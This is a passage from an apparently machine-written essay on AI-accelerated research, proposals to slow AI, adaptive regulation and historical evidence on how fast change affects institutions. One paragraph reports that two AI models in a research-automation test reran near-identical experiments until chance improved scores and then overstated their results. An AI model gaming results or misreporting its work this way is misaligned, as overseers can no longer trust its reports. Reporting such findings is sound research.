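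That figure is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. If so, the pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level without that help.

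Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

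Part of the acceleration may come from the switch to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability since 2023, and the best explanation was this switch. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline period includes both older models and reasoning models, so some of the doubling might reflect the switch.

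AI still struggled to do a whole research project by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and both overstated their results in their reports.

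Newer models that probably knew the published method also failed to match it fully, so the bottleneck was carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. But Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and they had newer models to test before they finished writing up the first results. This test is also compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can speed up research considerably without being able to do all of it.

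Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the acceleration could not yet sustain itself. They put the rise in research productivity at fourfold over sixteen points of capability, which compounds to about 9% per point, below the threshold of 15%. Below that threshold, progress would slow down if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. Companies can't keep adding them at the present rate indefinitely. Spending that began at 1% of GDP and doubled every year would exceed GDP within seven years. Local opposition could slow growth sooner. It stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

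Cunningham and colleagues think progress is likely to come in spurts, because AI helps more with some parts of research than others. Suppose building a model takes two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total only to just over 50. Progress then stalls until AI or people can improve the other process.

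A stall of this kind could look like the end of the upheaval, as the Weimar Republic's calm years did. A government that wrote permanent AI laws during the stall might find them obsolete after the next burst of change.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human researchers, less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. This evidence is consistent with the view that change will eventually end, since that view allows for a period of acceleration first, but it gives no sign that the end is near.

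### Slowing AI down deliberately

People could also choose to slow the change before inventors run out of ideas or companies run out of electricity. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and described possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require developers to assess risks, undergo outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

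Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed instead that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The suggested measure is *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score.

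Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected to the use of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without improving its text prediction.

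David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would be shaping the rules in their own favour, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for his regulatory proposals. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development but that passing a law could be slow.

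The waiting period in Amodei's plan would give institutions only a little more time. Suppose a company once needed twelve months to build a much stronger model and now needs six. Waiting 60 to 90 days would lengthen the interval to eight or nine months, recovering between a third and a half of the lost time. The wait would have more effect if research sped up further. If AI could build each much stronger model in a day, a 60-day wait would limit a company to about six a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. The company might respond by making each model a larger advance, or by making many small improvements that didn't count as a much stronger model.

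A few extra months could let regulators test a model and update technical rules. But people need far longer than that to build careers, parties and habits around a new institution. The Weimar Republic had ten years before the Depression, and even that was not enough.

Altman and Brockman's limits could hold longer, because they have no fixed end date. But a company could go beyond a limit as soon as it had adequate safeguards, and engineers might build those safeguards long before courts and legislatures had adjusted to the previous generation of AI.

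Slowing AI could help more by making shifts in power more gradual. In the earlier worked example, the two sides could keep the peace if power shifted over eight years, but not over four. Halving the pace of AI progress might therefore save an agreement, even if it gave institutions little time to settle. But the slowdown would have to include the leading developers in every country. If only American companies waited, foreign rivals would gain on them during each wait, which would itself shift power.

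## The view that lasting rules can govern continuing change

Amodei's waiting period would fix a rule for how AI may advance while letting AI keep changing. Some writers think many institutions could work this way after an intelligence explosion. They argue that institutions have layers, so they need not be either permanent or in constant upheaval. In Ostrom's terms, operational rules could change every few months while the collective-choice and constitutional rules for changing them stayed the same. Whether institutions had settled would then depend on which layer one looked at, much as critical-juncture theorists ask which institution a juncture was critical for.

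### A regulator with a moving threshold

Suppose a legislature creates an agency to test powerful AI models before companies release them. At first the agency tests every model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. But researchers keep finding better methods, so each year a given level of capability takes only a third as much computation as the year before. Two years later, a company can train a model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations that is as capable as one that originally took 10²⁶. If the legislature had written the 10²⁶ threshold into the statute, the company could release its new model without a test.

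The legislature therefore leaves the number out of the law and enacts a procedure for setting it. Every three months the agency publishes its latest test results and proposes a new threshold. Companies and the public have 30 days to comment, and then a five-member board votes. Anyone affected can ask a court to check whether the board followed the procedure. If research continues at the same pace, the board lowers the threshold by about 24% each quarter. After ten years it has set forty thresholds under the same procedure.

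The procedure for setting the threshold is an institutional equilibrium as long as nobody able to replace it expects to gain by doing so. A company that dislikes the current threshold may still support the procedure, because it can argue for a different number in three months. No single threshold is an equilibrium, because the board soon expects to do better by changing it.

| Layer | What stays the same | What changes | Who could overturn it |
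|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Nothing for longer than three months | The number | Three of the five board members |
| Procedure | The timetable, comment period and vote | The evidence before the board | A majority of the legislature |
| Constitution | How legislators pass laws and courts review them | The party in government | A supermajority, by amendment |
| Obedience to the constitution | Officials, soldiers and companies follow lawful orders | The people in those roles | Anyone with enough force, money or computing power |

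The first three layers let institutions respond to new facts. The last is not a formal rule, and the other three depend on it. If one company gained the power to ignore the government, even a well-designed procedure for updating thresholds would not restrain that company. Layers therefore deal better with rules going out of date than with abrupt shifts in power.

Even a flexible procedure contains fixed assumptions. The board can change the number of operations, but it can't decide that computation is the wrong thing to measure. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, find this problem in the European Union's AI Act, which lets a regulator adjust many details but applies some duties to models rather than to the companies that make them. As a result, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has made a new one.

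They still prefer thresholds that an agency can update. Their example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, changing the $100 million figure would have taken another bill.

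### Rules for trial and error

In *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), the economist Douglass North called the general idea *adaptive efficiency*. A society has it if its rules encourage people to try new things, learn from the results and abandon what fails. This differs from making the best use of the resources and techniques a society already has. North favoured rules that let many people make separate attempts, because nobody knows in advance which solutions will work. Bankruptcy law, for instance, can stay much the same for decades while companies form and fail under it.

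North admitted that economists were far from knowing everything that produces adaptive efficiency. An intelligence explosion would also make it harder for a society to learn by trial and error. A society can't learn from an error that destroys it, and if a policy takes two years to show results but technology transforms the problem after one, the results arrive too late to guide the next attempt.

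Constitutions apply a similar idea to government by including a procedure for amending them. The procedure can be demanding, as in the United States, where three quarters of the states must ratify each amendment and only 27 amendments have passed. Germany's Basic Law is easier to amend, requiring two thirds of each legislative chamber, and has changed more than sixty times since 1949. But no amendment may abolish democracy, the protection of human dignity or the federal system, and these have stayed in place throughout.

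The drafters of the Basic Law had seen the danger of an unrestricted amendment procedure. In March 1933 the German parliament used the Weimar constitution's amendment procedure to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The measure got the necessary two-thirds majority after the government had arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and while storm troopers were in the building. A ban on such amendments would have made the measure plainly illegal, but it would not have removed the threat of force against deputies.

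### New rules under the same elite

Formal rules can also change a great deal without much effect. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled this in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), where a small elite and a large group of citizens compete to control economic policy. Democracy gives the citizens more *de jure* power, or power under the formal rules. The elite can respond by gaining more *de facto* power through lobbying, bribery or armed force. Citizens rarely do the same, because anyone who did the work of organising would share the benefit with all the others.

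A simplified version shows how the elite can cancel out a reform. Suppose control of policy is worth 9 units to the elite. Let *x* be the amount the elite spends minus the advantage that formal rules give the citizens, and let the elite's chance of control be *x*/(1 + *x*). Under a dictatorship the citizens have no formal advantage, so *x* is the amount the elite spends. If it spends 1 unit, it has a one-in-two chance of control and an expected gain of 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. If it spends 2, its chance is two in three and its expected gain is 6 − 2 = 4. If it spends 3, its chance is three in four, but its expected gain falls to 6.75 − 3 = 3.75. The elite therefore spends 2.

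Now suppose a democratic reform gives the citizens an advantage worth 1 unit. The elite does best by spending 3 units, which returns *x* to 2 and the elite's chance of control to two in three. The reform makes the elite spend one more unit but does not make policy more likely to favour the citizens.

A larger reform would work, because if the citizens' advantage were worth 5 units, the elite would have to spend 7 to get an expected 6 and would give up. Small formal changes might therefore have no effect for a long time and then a large effect once enough had added up.

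Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical example is the American South. After the Civil War, constitutional amendments abolished slavery and gave Black men the vote. But the planters kept most of the land, and white elites regained political control through violence, poll taxes and literacy tests. A low-wage plantation economy lasted until about the Second World War.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats regular change as proof that an institution is working. The agency in the earlier example could set forty thresholds in ten years, each just high enough to exempt the best-connected company's models. The procedure would be stable and the rules would look responsive, but the same company would benefit every time. One has to look at who gains from a procedure's decisions to find out whether someone has captured it.

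Several proposals would make capture harder. Winter and Bullock want governments to hire more technical experts, and to protect employees who report dangers even when their company has broken no law. An agency would then depend less on what companies choose to tell it. Winter and Bullock also suggest requiring governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. MacAskill recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and that several branches of government oversee it, so that no leader can make all of it loyal to them personally.

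Citizens may also organise more than Acemoglu and Robinson's model allows. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes power from people who hardly resist. He points to the machine-breaking revolts of early nineteenth-century England and to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers. But the English revolts had little direct effect, so resistance may not prevent capture.

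### Fixing some rules to keep others open

MacAskill thinks some rules must be permanent, or nearly so, to keep other things open. Without any fixed rules, the ideology that produced the greatest military power could suppress all the others. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes him calling this the *lock-in paradox*, because people must lock in "some institutions and ideas" to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

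Separating the rules from the choices made under them partly resolves the paradox. For example, a country keeps voters free to change their government by not letting each government rewrite the election rules. MacAskill applies this idea to the whole world. He suggests protecting some forms of free speech and setting international norms to stop any one country from becoming too populous, as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. A Happier World, a video series based on his book, adds freer migration and charter cities, which would try out different laws on a small scale. It cites Shenzhen, where China introduced more liberal economic policies in 1979 and later copied them elsewhere.

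Someone would have to decide which rules to make permanent and then enforce them. Hanson objects that a central power able to limit competition between nations might cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. Schliesser (2023) objects in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's legislators without its consent. MacAskill wants open-minded and exploratory values to guide the future, but many people hold closed or cautious views and would find some of his aims repugnant. Schliesser expects them to resist, so a rule meant to keep every option open can lead to conflict over which options it should protect.

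MacAskill hopes society will reach a condition he calls *viatopia*. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes it as a stage from which society could go on to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. Society would be like a teenager who gets a good education before she knows what she wants to do. A viatopia would keep a wide variety of futures possible and help people reflect on their values, through structures stable enough that nobody could easily overturn them. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he compares the approach to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions and left room for experiment.

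The description is still too general to identify an institutional equilibrium. MacAskill offers his list of features as provisional, and the list includes no reason why powerful people would leave such a society alone.

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests two ways to begin. The country leading in AI could pause development for a month, then decide whether to extend the pause. Or it could invite every country to a one-month convention to write a constitution for the world after AGI. If a month proved too short, the delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. Short commitments are easier to agree on than long ones, and each decision to renew would draw on better information and better AI advice.

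Jacob Watts, commenting on the proposal, points out that a series of ever-longer constitutions might also lead gradually to lock-in. MacAskill himself describes how a government could use a short hold on power to secure a longer one. Avoiding this would depend on whether the delegates could really refuse to renew the constitution.

That depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. If the old constitution expires, whoever has gained the most power during the year can dictate the next one, and the commitment problem returns. If it stays in force until the delegates replace it, the people it favours can block any change. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson proposed to James Madison that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that this would encourage factions and risk leaving the country without a government.

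Winter and Bullock's *radical optionality* is a more limited programme that asks governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now, while quickly building the ability to regulate well if they need to. The argument starts from the real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, but its military uses will make some government oversight unavoidable. Governments need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write flexible laws, so they will probably be too late if they wait until the danger is obvious.

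Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to spend almost without limit on preparation, even if most of the money is wasted. They would require companies to report on their models and eventually submit to audits. They opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023, probably wouldn't reverse the ban or pass federal laws to fill the gap. They don't recommend broader emergency powers, which would also give governments more options, because a government could use them to punish opponents or entrench itself.

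A legislature can also pass a rule now that takes effect only when certain conditions are met. LawAI, the legal research institute that Winter directs, gives the example of a law restricting exports of dangerous AI models. It would come into force a month after the US commerce secretary found that software could identify the models the law covered, with error rates of at most 1% and for no more than $10,000 per model. The two sides of the debate could agree on such a law without agreeing on when AI will reach that point. But LawAI concedes that an administration hostile to regulation could delay the finding, so the fixed rule would still depend on who held office.

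### Whether procedures could keep up

A procedure that works at today's pace may be too slow during an intelligence explosion. In the regulator example, the gap between the threshold and the technology grows until the board next votes. The table shows how much less computation a company would need by that vote to match a model that was at the threshold when the board set it.

| Pace of research | Time between updates | Fall in computation needed |
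|---|---|---|
| Original | Two years | 89% |
| Original | Three months | 24% |
| Twice as fast | Three months | 42% |
| Ten times as fast | Three months | 94% |
| Ten times as fast | Nine days | 24% |

If change were ten times as fast, quarterly updates would leave a larger gap than a new statute every two years leaves at the original pace. To keep the gap at 24%, the board would have to vote every nine days, which is impossible with a 30-day comment period. The legislature could drop the comment period, but Winter and Bullock acknowledge that acting this quickly reduces public input.

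The board could instead publicly debate a formula and let the agency's software recalculate the threshold whenever new test results arrived. The threshold could then change as fast as the technology, even though people set the formula at a human pace. This is the most promising reply to the objection about slowness, but it works only while the formula measures the right thing. Companies would also have a strong incentive to make their models look weaker on the tests it used.

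Institutions might not need to move that fast in most fields. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating its own research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and Narayanan had already described AI as a transformative but "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025.

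They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their own test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is compatible with this gap because it concerned well-specified tasks.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the upper layers of government would have more time than the speed of AI research suggests. A labour law has to change when employers reorganise work, which may happen years after a model can first do that work. But some effects don't depend on society reorganising. A single team could use a new model for a cyberattack on the day the model finished training, so rules about testing and security would have to keep up with what models can do.

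Kapoor and colleagues think existing institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform, and they don't want to preserve every delay. They ask whether regulators could make drug testing faster, perhaps by doing more of it on computers. Faster testing would bring benefits sooner, but it would also remove some of the delay that gives other institutions time to adjust.

Upheaval could also come before the technology. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect advanced AI, whether or not it arrives. He compares such expectations to a bank run, in which customers who fear that a bank will collapse withdraw their money and cause the collapse. If companies expected a regulator to be powerless within a year, they might stop cooperating immediately, and the regulator would become powerless sooner. This could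 happen even if AI were adopted slowly.

Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union's labour protections might soften the loss of jobs, and China's ruling party might control both AI and public debate about it, while the United States has regulated less. Procedures could therefore last in some countries and fail in others. But lasting procedures in the European Union would do little about a model that someone elsewhere had already released.

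### Rules that constrain nobody

A flexible rule can survive any change in technology if it is adjusted until it no longer requires anything of anyone. Suppose the regulator's board raised the threshold to 10⁴⁰ operations. The board could still hold every vote and comment period on time, but no company would ever have to submit a model.

The same can happen to rules about procedure. In 2011 the British Parliament passed a law that allowed early elections only if two thirds of the House of Commons voted for one or the government lost a vote of no confidence. In 2019 the government failed three times to get two thirds. It then proposed a short law that set an election date, and Parliament passed it. This needed only an ordinary majority, because Parliament was free to legislate around its earlier rule.

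A rule constrains people only if it sometimes stops someone powerful from doing what they want. The legislature could give the agency less freedom, for instance by requiring every threshold to cover at least the five most capable models. But that requirement could go out of date too. Five might be too few if fifty companies could build dangerous models, and covering five might be pointless if one company was far ahead of the rest. The more precisely the legislature specifies what the agency must achieve, the more likely new technology is to make the specification wrong.

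Legislators could reduce this problem by fixing aims and leaving the means open. Germany's Basic Law does something similar by protecting human dignity from amendment without listing everything that would violate it. Judges then decide what the aim requires in new circumstances, so how well it constrains the government depends largely on who appoints the judges and whether the government obeys their rulings.

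### The search for acceptable equilibria

An arrangement may be stable and still be bad for most people. In July 2025 David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and his colleagues held a workshop on what kinds of civilisation could last after AGI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes talks by speakers who disagreed about whether competition would allow a good outcome. Joe Carlsmith asked whether cooperative groups could survive alongside rivals that devoted everything to copying themselves and gathering resources. Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued that technological competition can push states to protect their own citizens less.

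Liam Patell replied to MacInnes with a model from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when the successful ones multiply. He argued that states can reach equilibria that preserve their citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. This gives some support to the view that lasting rules can work, but an agreement that held between the United States and China might not hold once several more countries had comparable AI.

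Duvenaud concluded that nobody had yet proposed an "especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He worried that the workshop would give the impression that experts had the problem under control.

A second workshop followed in December 2025 and a third in May 2026. The announcement of the third, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, still listed among its questions what good stable states people might hope to reach and whether any equilibrium would preserve human values that give no competitive advantage. The advertised speakers included Hammond, who expects liberal democracy to give way to new institutions, and Paul Christiano, whose topic was a "typical, reasonably-good future".

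## What past and present periods of fast change show about institutions

Many institutions have been through unusually fast economic growth, though none has been through an intelligence explosion. Social scientists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether such growth brings governments down. Their evidence offers a rough test of the claim that fast change prevents institutions from settling.

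### Why growth might be destabilising

Olson (1963) argued in *Rapid Economic Growth as a Destabilizing Force* that rapid growth makes poor countries less stable, at a time when many American officials assumed that growth would make them more stable. In Olson's account, rapid growth pulls people away from the families, castes and guilds that used to hold their loyalty. It makes some people rich while the old elite keeps its political power and social standing, and it ruins others, so winners and losers both have reason to resent the existing order. It also brings people into cities, where ideas spread faster and protests are easier to organise.

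Olson thought rapid growth could make most people poorer for a time. The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006), a later assessment of his article, gives his three reasons: a country that invests heavily has less left to consume, prices often rise faster than wages, and a few people may take most of the gains. Suppose five families earn 8, 10, 12, 20 and 30 units a year, and after some years of growth they earn 7, 9, 11, 25 and 48. Their average income has risen by 25%, but three of the five are poorer.

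Olson's examples included Russia under the last tsar and Cuba before Castro, both of which had grown quickly before their revolutions. He picked cases that suited his argument, and one was a poor choice because the rising Communist vote he cited in 1950s Czechoslovakia came from elections the Communists controlled. He conceded that it would be "absurd" to explain political instability by growth alone.

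Huntington (1968), in *Political Order in Changing Societies*, drew on Olson's list but gave growth itself a smaller role. In his account, schools, cities and newspapers show people a better life, and their wants grow faster than the economy can satisfy them. People who can't get ahead by moving or changing jobs turn to politics. If parties, legislatures and courts are too weak to handle their demands, the result is riots, coups and revolts. He summarised the argument in three ratios:

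Social mobilisation / economic development = social frustration

Social frustration / mobility opportunities = political participation

Political participation / political institutionalisation = political instability

Social mobilisation here means the spread of education, city life and mass media. Institutionalisation means the strength of political organisations and procedures. Most of these quantities have no units, so the ratios are shorthand. They imply that economic development reduces frustration if nothing else changes, and that participation could double without causing disorder if political institutions became twice as strong.

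Huntington reported a study that compared what people in 62 countries wanted with what they had. Of the 26 countries with a small gap, six were highly unstable. Of the 36 with a large gap, only two were highly stable. But in his figures on growth in 53 countries, mostly in the 1950s, faster growth went with less political violence (a correlation of −0.43, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Five of the six slowest-growing countries had ten or more deaths per million people from domestic political violence between 1950 and 1962, while none of the seven fastest-growing did. Among the 34 poorer countries, the correlation almost disappeared, at −0.07.

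Later events supported part of the theory. In a foreword to a later edition of Huntington's book, Francis Fukuyama calls the Iranian revolution of 1978 the most notable example of social change outpacing institutions. He also notes that the developing world had far more coups and revolts before 1968 than after, which suggests that Huntington was partly describing a transition. In a thesis on 27 European societies, Kelley found that the pace of social and economic change affected stability only in the societies that were not yet highly modernised.

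The theory's weakest point is that an institution's strength is hard to judge before a crisis. Huntington ranked the Soviet Union with the United States and Britain as a country whose government really governed, but the Soviet Union collapsed 23 years after his book appeared. If people can recognise weak institutions only after they fall, the theory can explain almost any outcome.

### Growth and the survival of regimes

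Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, tested Olson's claim on 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They classified 101 regimes as democracies and 123 as dictatorships, and left out six countries that depended on oil. They then counted how often each kind of regime fell in the year after its economy grew or shrank.

| Income per person in the previous year | Democracies that fell, per year | Dictatorships that fell, per year |
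|---|---|---|
| Fell or stayed the same | 5.2% (19 of 363) | 2.6% (21 of 803) |
| Grew | 1.6% (20 of 1,248) | 1.8% (28 of 1,577) |

Democracies with very fast growth did not fall more often either. Those growing by more than 5% a year fell at a rate of 1.3%, compared with 1.7% for other growing democracies. Only 20 democracies fell while growing, so the difference could be due to chance. Przeworski and Limongi concluded that the hypothesis that rapid growth destabilises regimes is "simply false".

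Olson's mechanisms might take decades, so a study that looks only one year ahead could miss them. Przeworski and Limongi also tested growth over longer periods and found that it made no difference. A single bad year was enough to endanger a democracy, whatever growth had come before. According to *Income Growth and Revolutions*, revolutions are more common when a slump follows a boom, but mostly because of the slump.

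Growth and stability might also go together because investors who expect a coup may stop investing, which slows the economy before the government falls. Burke (2011), in *Economic Growth and Political Survival*, therefore looked only at changes in growth that came from outside a country's politics. He used world prices for the country's commodity exports, growth in the countries that bought its exports, rainfall and temperature. In data on 160 countries from 1963 to 2001, one extra percentage point of growth cut the chance of a change of leader the next year by 1.1 percentage points, or about 7% of the usual chance. The estimate was about the same for democracies and autocracies. The weather data alone gave no clear result.

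Burke studied leaders, however, and a country can replace its leader without changing any institution. His estimates for coups, assassinations and other irregular removals are more relevant here. One extra percentage point of growth cut the yearly chance of such a removal by about half a percentage point. Burke later extended the data to 162 countries from 1962 to 2006 and again found that growth helped leaders stay in office.

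*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers a much longer period, with more than 1,900 regimes since 1789. Its estimates imply that each extra percentage point of growth lowered the odds of a regime breaking down the next year by about 1.5% over the whole period and about 4% after 1946. Growth made coups and popular uprisings less likely, but not reforms by governments themselves. When Djuve and colleagues split the data into four periods, the effect was statistically clear only from 1913 to 1995.

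They also found that breakdowns were unusually rare between 1881 and 1913. Electric power, telephones and motor cars all spread during those years, so rapid technological change does not always bring regimes down. But Europe was mostly at peace, and colonial empires ruled much of the rest of the world.

Together, these studies are strong evidence against Olson's general claim. They provide less evidence about an intelligence explosion, because past growth has rarely exceeded 10% a year for long. An economy growing at 2% a year would have to speed up to about 22% a year to fit a century of growth into a decade. Przeworski and Limongi had too few cases near that rate to examine them separately, and put every rate above 5% in one group.

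The reasons growth helps governments might also stop applying. Burke suggests that a strong economy lets leaders pay for services and buy off opponents, and that people with good jobs have less time to organise against the government. Both reasons assume that growth reaches a government's supporters or creates work. If AI did the work, output could rise rapidly while wages fell, as in the example of the five families. Rapid growth would then come with high unemployment, whereas in the past unemployment has usually fallen when the economy grew quickly.

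Great wealth might still protect democracy. Przeworski and Limongi found that 32 democracies had spent a combined 736 years with an income per person above $6,055 (in 1985 dollars), and none had fallen while above that level. They suggest that people with high incomes gain less from seizing everything by force, because each extra dollar matters less to them. The same effect would help a society made rich by AI if it shared the wealth widely. But this explanation concerns fights over income, and people might also fight to avoid falling permanently under someone else's power.

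### What makes constitutions last

Either a regime or its constitution can outlast the other. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 national constitutional systems since 1789. They lasted 17 years on average. About 7% ended within two years, and about 19% were expected to last at least 50.

Elkins and colleagues consider a leader who wants to do something the constitution forbids. The leader can obey the constitution, amend it, persuade a court to reinterpret it, or discard it. Discarding it becomes more attractive if amendment and reinterpretation are very difficult. Brazil's constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election, and in 1937 he replaced it. In the 1990s, when Brazil had a constitution that was easier to amend, another president got the ban on re-election lifted without replacing the constitution.

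The data fit this account. A constitution that was easier to amend than most had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was harder to amend than most. If the risk of ending were the same every year, it would be about 0.7% a year for the flexible constitution and 4% for the rigid one. Constitutions that let courts review laws had a 43% lower risk of ending at any given time. Coups more than doubled the risk, and defeat in war raised it by about half. Long, detailed constitutions lasted longer than short ones, although Elkins and colleagues had expected the opposite.

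These associations may not be causal, because countries with peaceful politics may be more willing to adopt flexible rules. The United States Constitution is an exception, having lasted a long time despite being hard to amend, although courts have supplied some of the flexibility that its amendment procedure lacks.

Elkins and colleagues predict that rigid constitutions will do especially badly when technology changes fast. They did not test this, because their data include no measure of technological change. Constitutions lasted an average of 21 years up to the First World War and 12 years afterwards, and the decline remained after they allowed for wars, coups and several other causes. Faster technological change might be responsible, but so might many other features of the twentieth century.

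A flexible constitution might also last because leaders can get what they want by amending it. The Brazilian president who won the right to run again stayed within the rules, but the change removed a limit on his power.

### Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Individual countries show more clearly which institutions lasted through fast change and why. The growth rates below for Britain and Japan are approximate and come from estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. The rates for South Korea and Singapore are calculated from the incomes Przeworski and Limongi report.

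| Country | Yearly growth in income per person | Main institutions that lasted | Main institutions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1832–1918 | About 1% | Parliament, monarchy, courts | Restricted electorate, Lords' veto |
| Japan, 1868–1912 | About 1.5% | Imperial throne | Shogunate, feudal domains, samurai privileges |
| South Korea, 1961–1987 | 6.8% | Presidency, economic ministries | Four constitutional orders |
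| Singapore, 1965–1990 | 7.7% | Parliament, ruling party, housing and savings agencies | Parts of the electoral system |

Britain is the usual example of peaceful adjustment. Parliament gave the vote to more middle-class men in 1832, to many urban workers in 1867, to many rural workers in 1884, and to nearly all men and most women over 30 in 1918. In the 1830s and 1840s it also rejected mass petitions from the Chartists, a working-class movement that demanded the vote for all men, and survived their protests. Later parliaments adopted five of the movement's six demands.

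Britain's voting reforms came 35, 17 and 34 years apart, which gave parties time to organise each new group of voters before the next one arrived. Slow growth may have helped by letting pressure build gradually. The American Interest, however, attributes Britain's calm more to well-understood rules than to the pace of growth, and notes that West Germany and Japan grew much faster after 1945 without upheaval. British institutions failed in Ireland, most of which left the United Kingdom in 1922 after a war of independence. Religion, land and national identity explain that failure better than growth does.

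In Japan the upheaval came before most of the growth. In 1868 a group of samurai overthrew the shogun, the military ruler, and restored the emperor's authority. Within ten years the new government had abolished more than 260 feudal domains, introduced conscription, ended the samurai's stipends and defeated a samurai rebellion. The technology that helped cause this was mainly foreign. American and European warships had shown that the shogun couldn't defend the country, so the old order fell because of a shift in military power, not because Japan itself was growing too fast.

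The new institutions lasted much longer. The constitution of 1889 remained in force through industrialisation and several wars, until Japan replaced it in 1947 under American occupation after losing the Second World War. But not everyone had accepted this settlement. Elkins and colleagues describe it as a way to consolidate authoritarian rule against demands for more democracy. Its most important fault, present from the start, was that it put the armed forces directly under the emperor, which helped officers escape civilian control in the 1930s.

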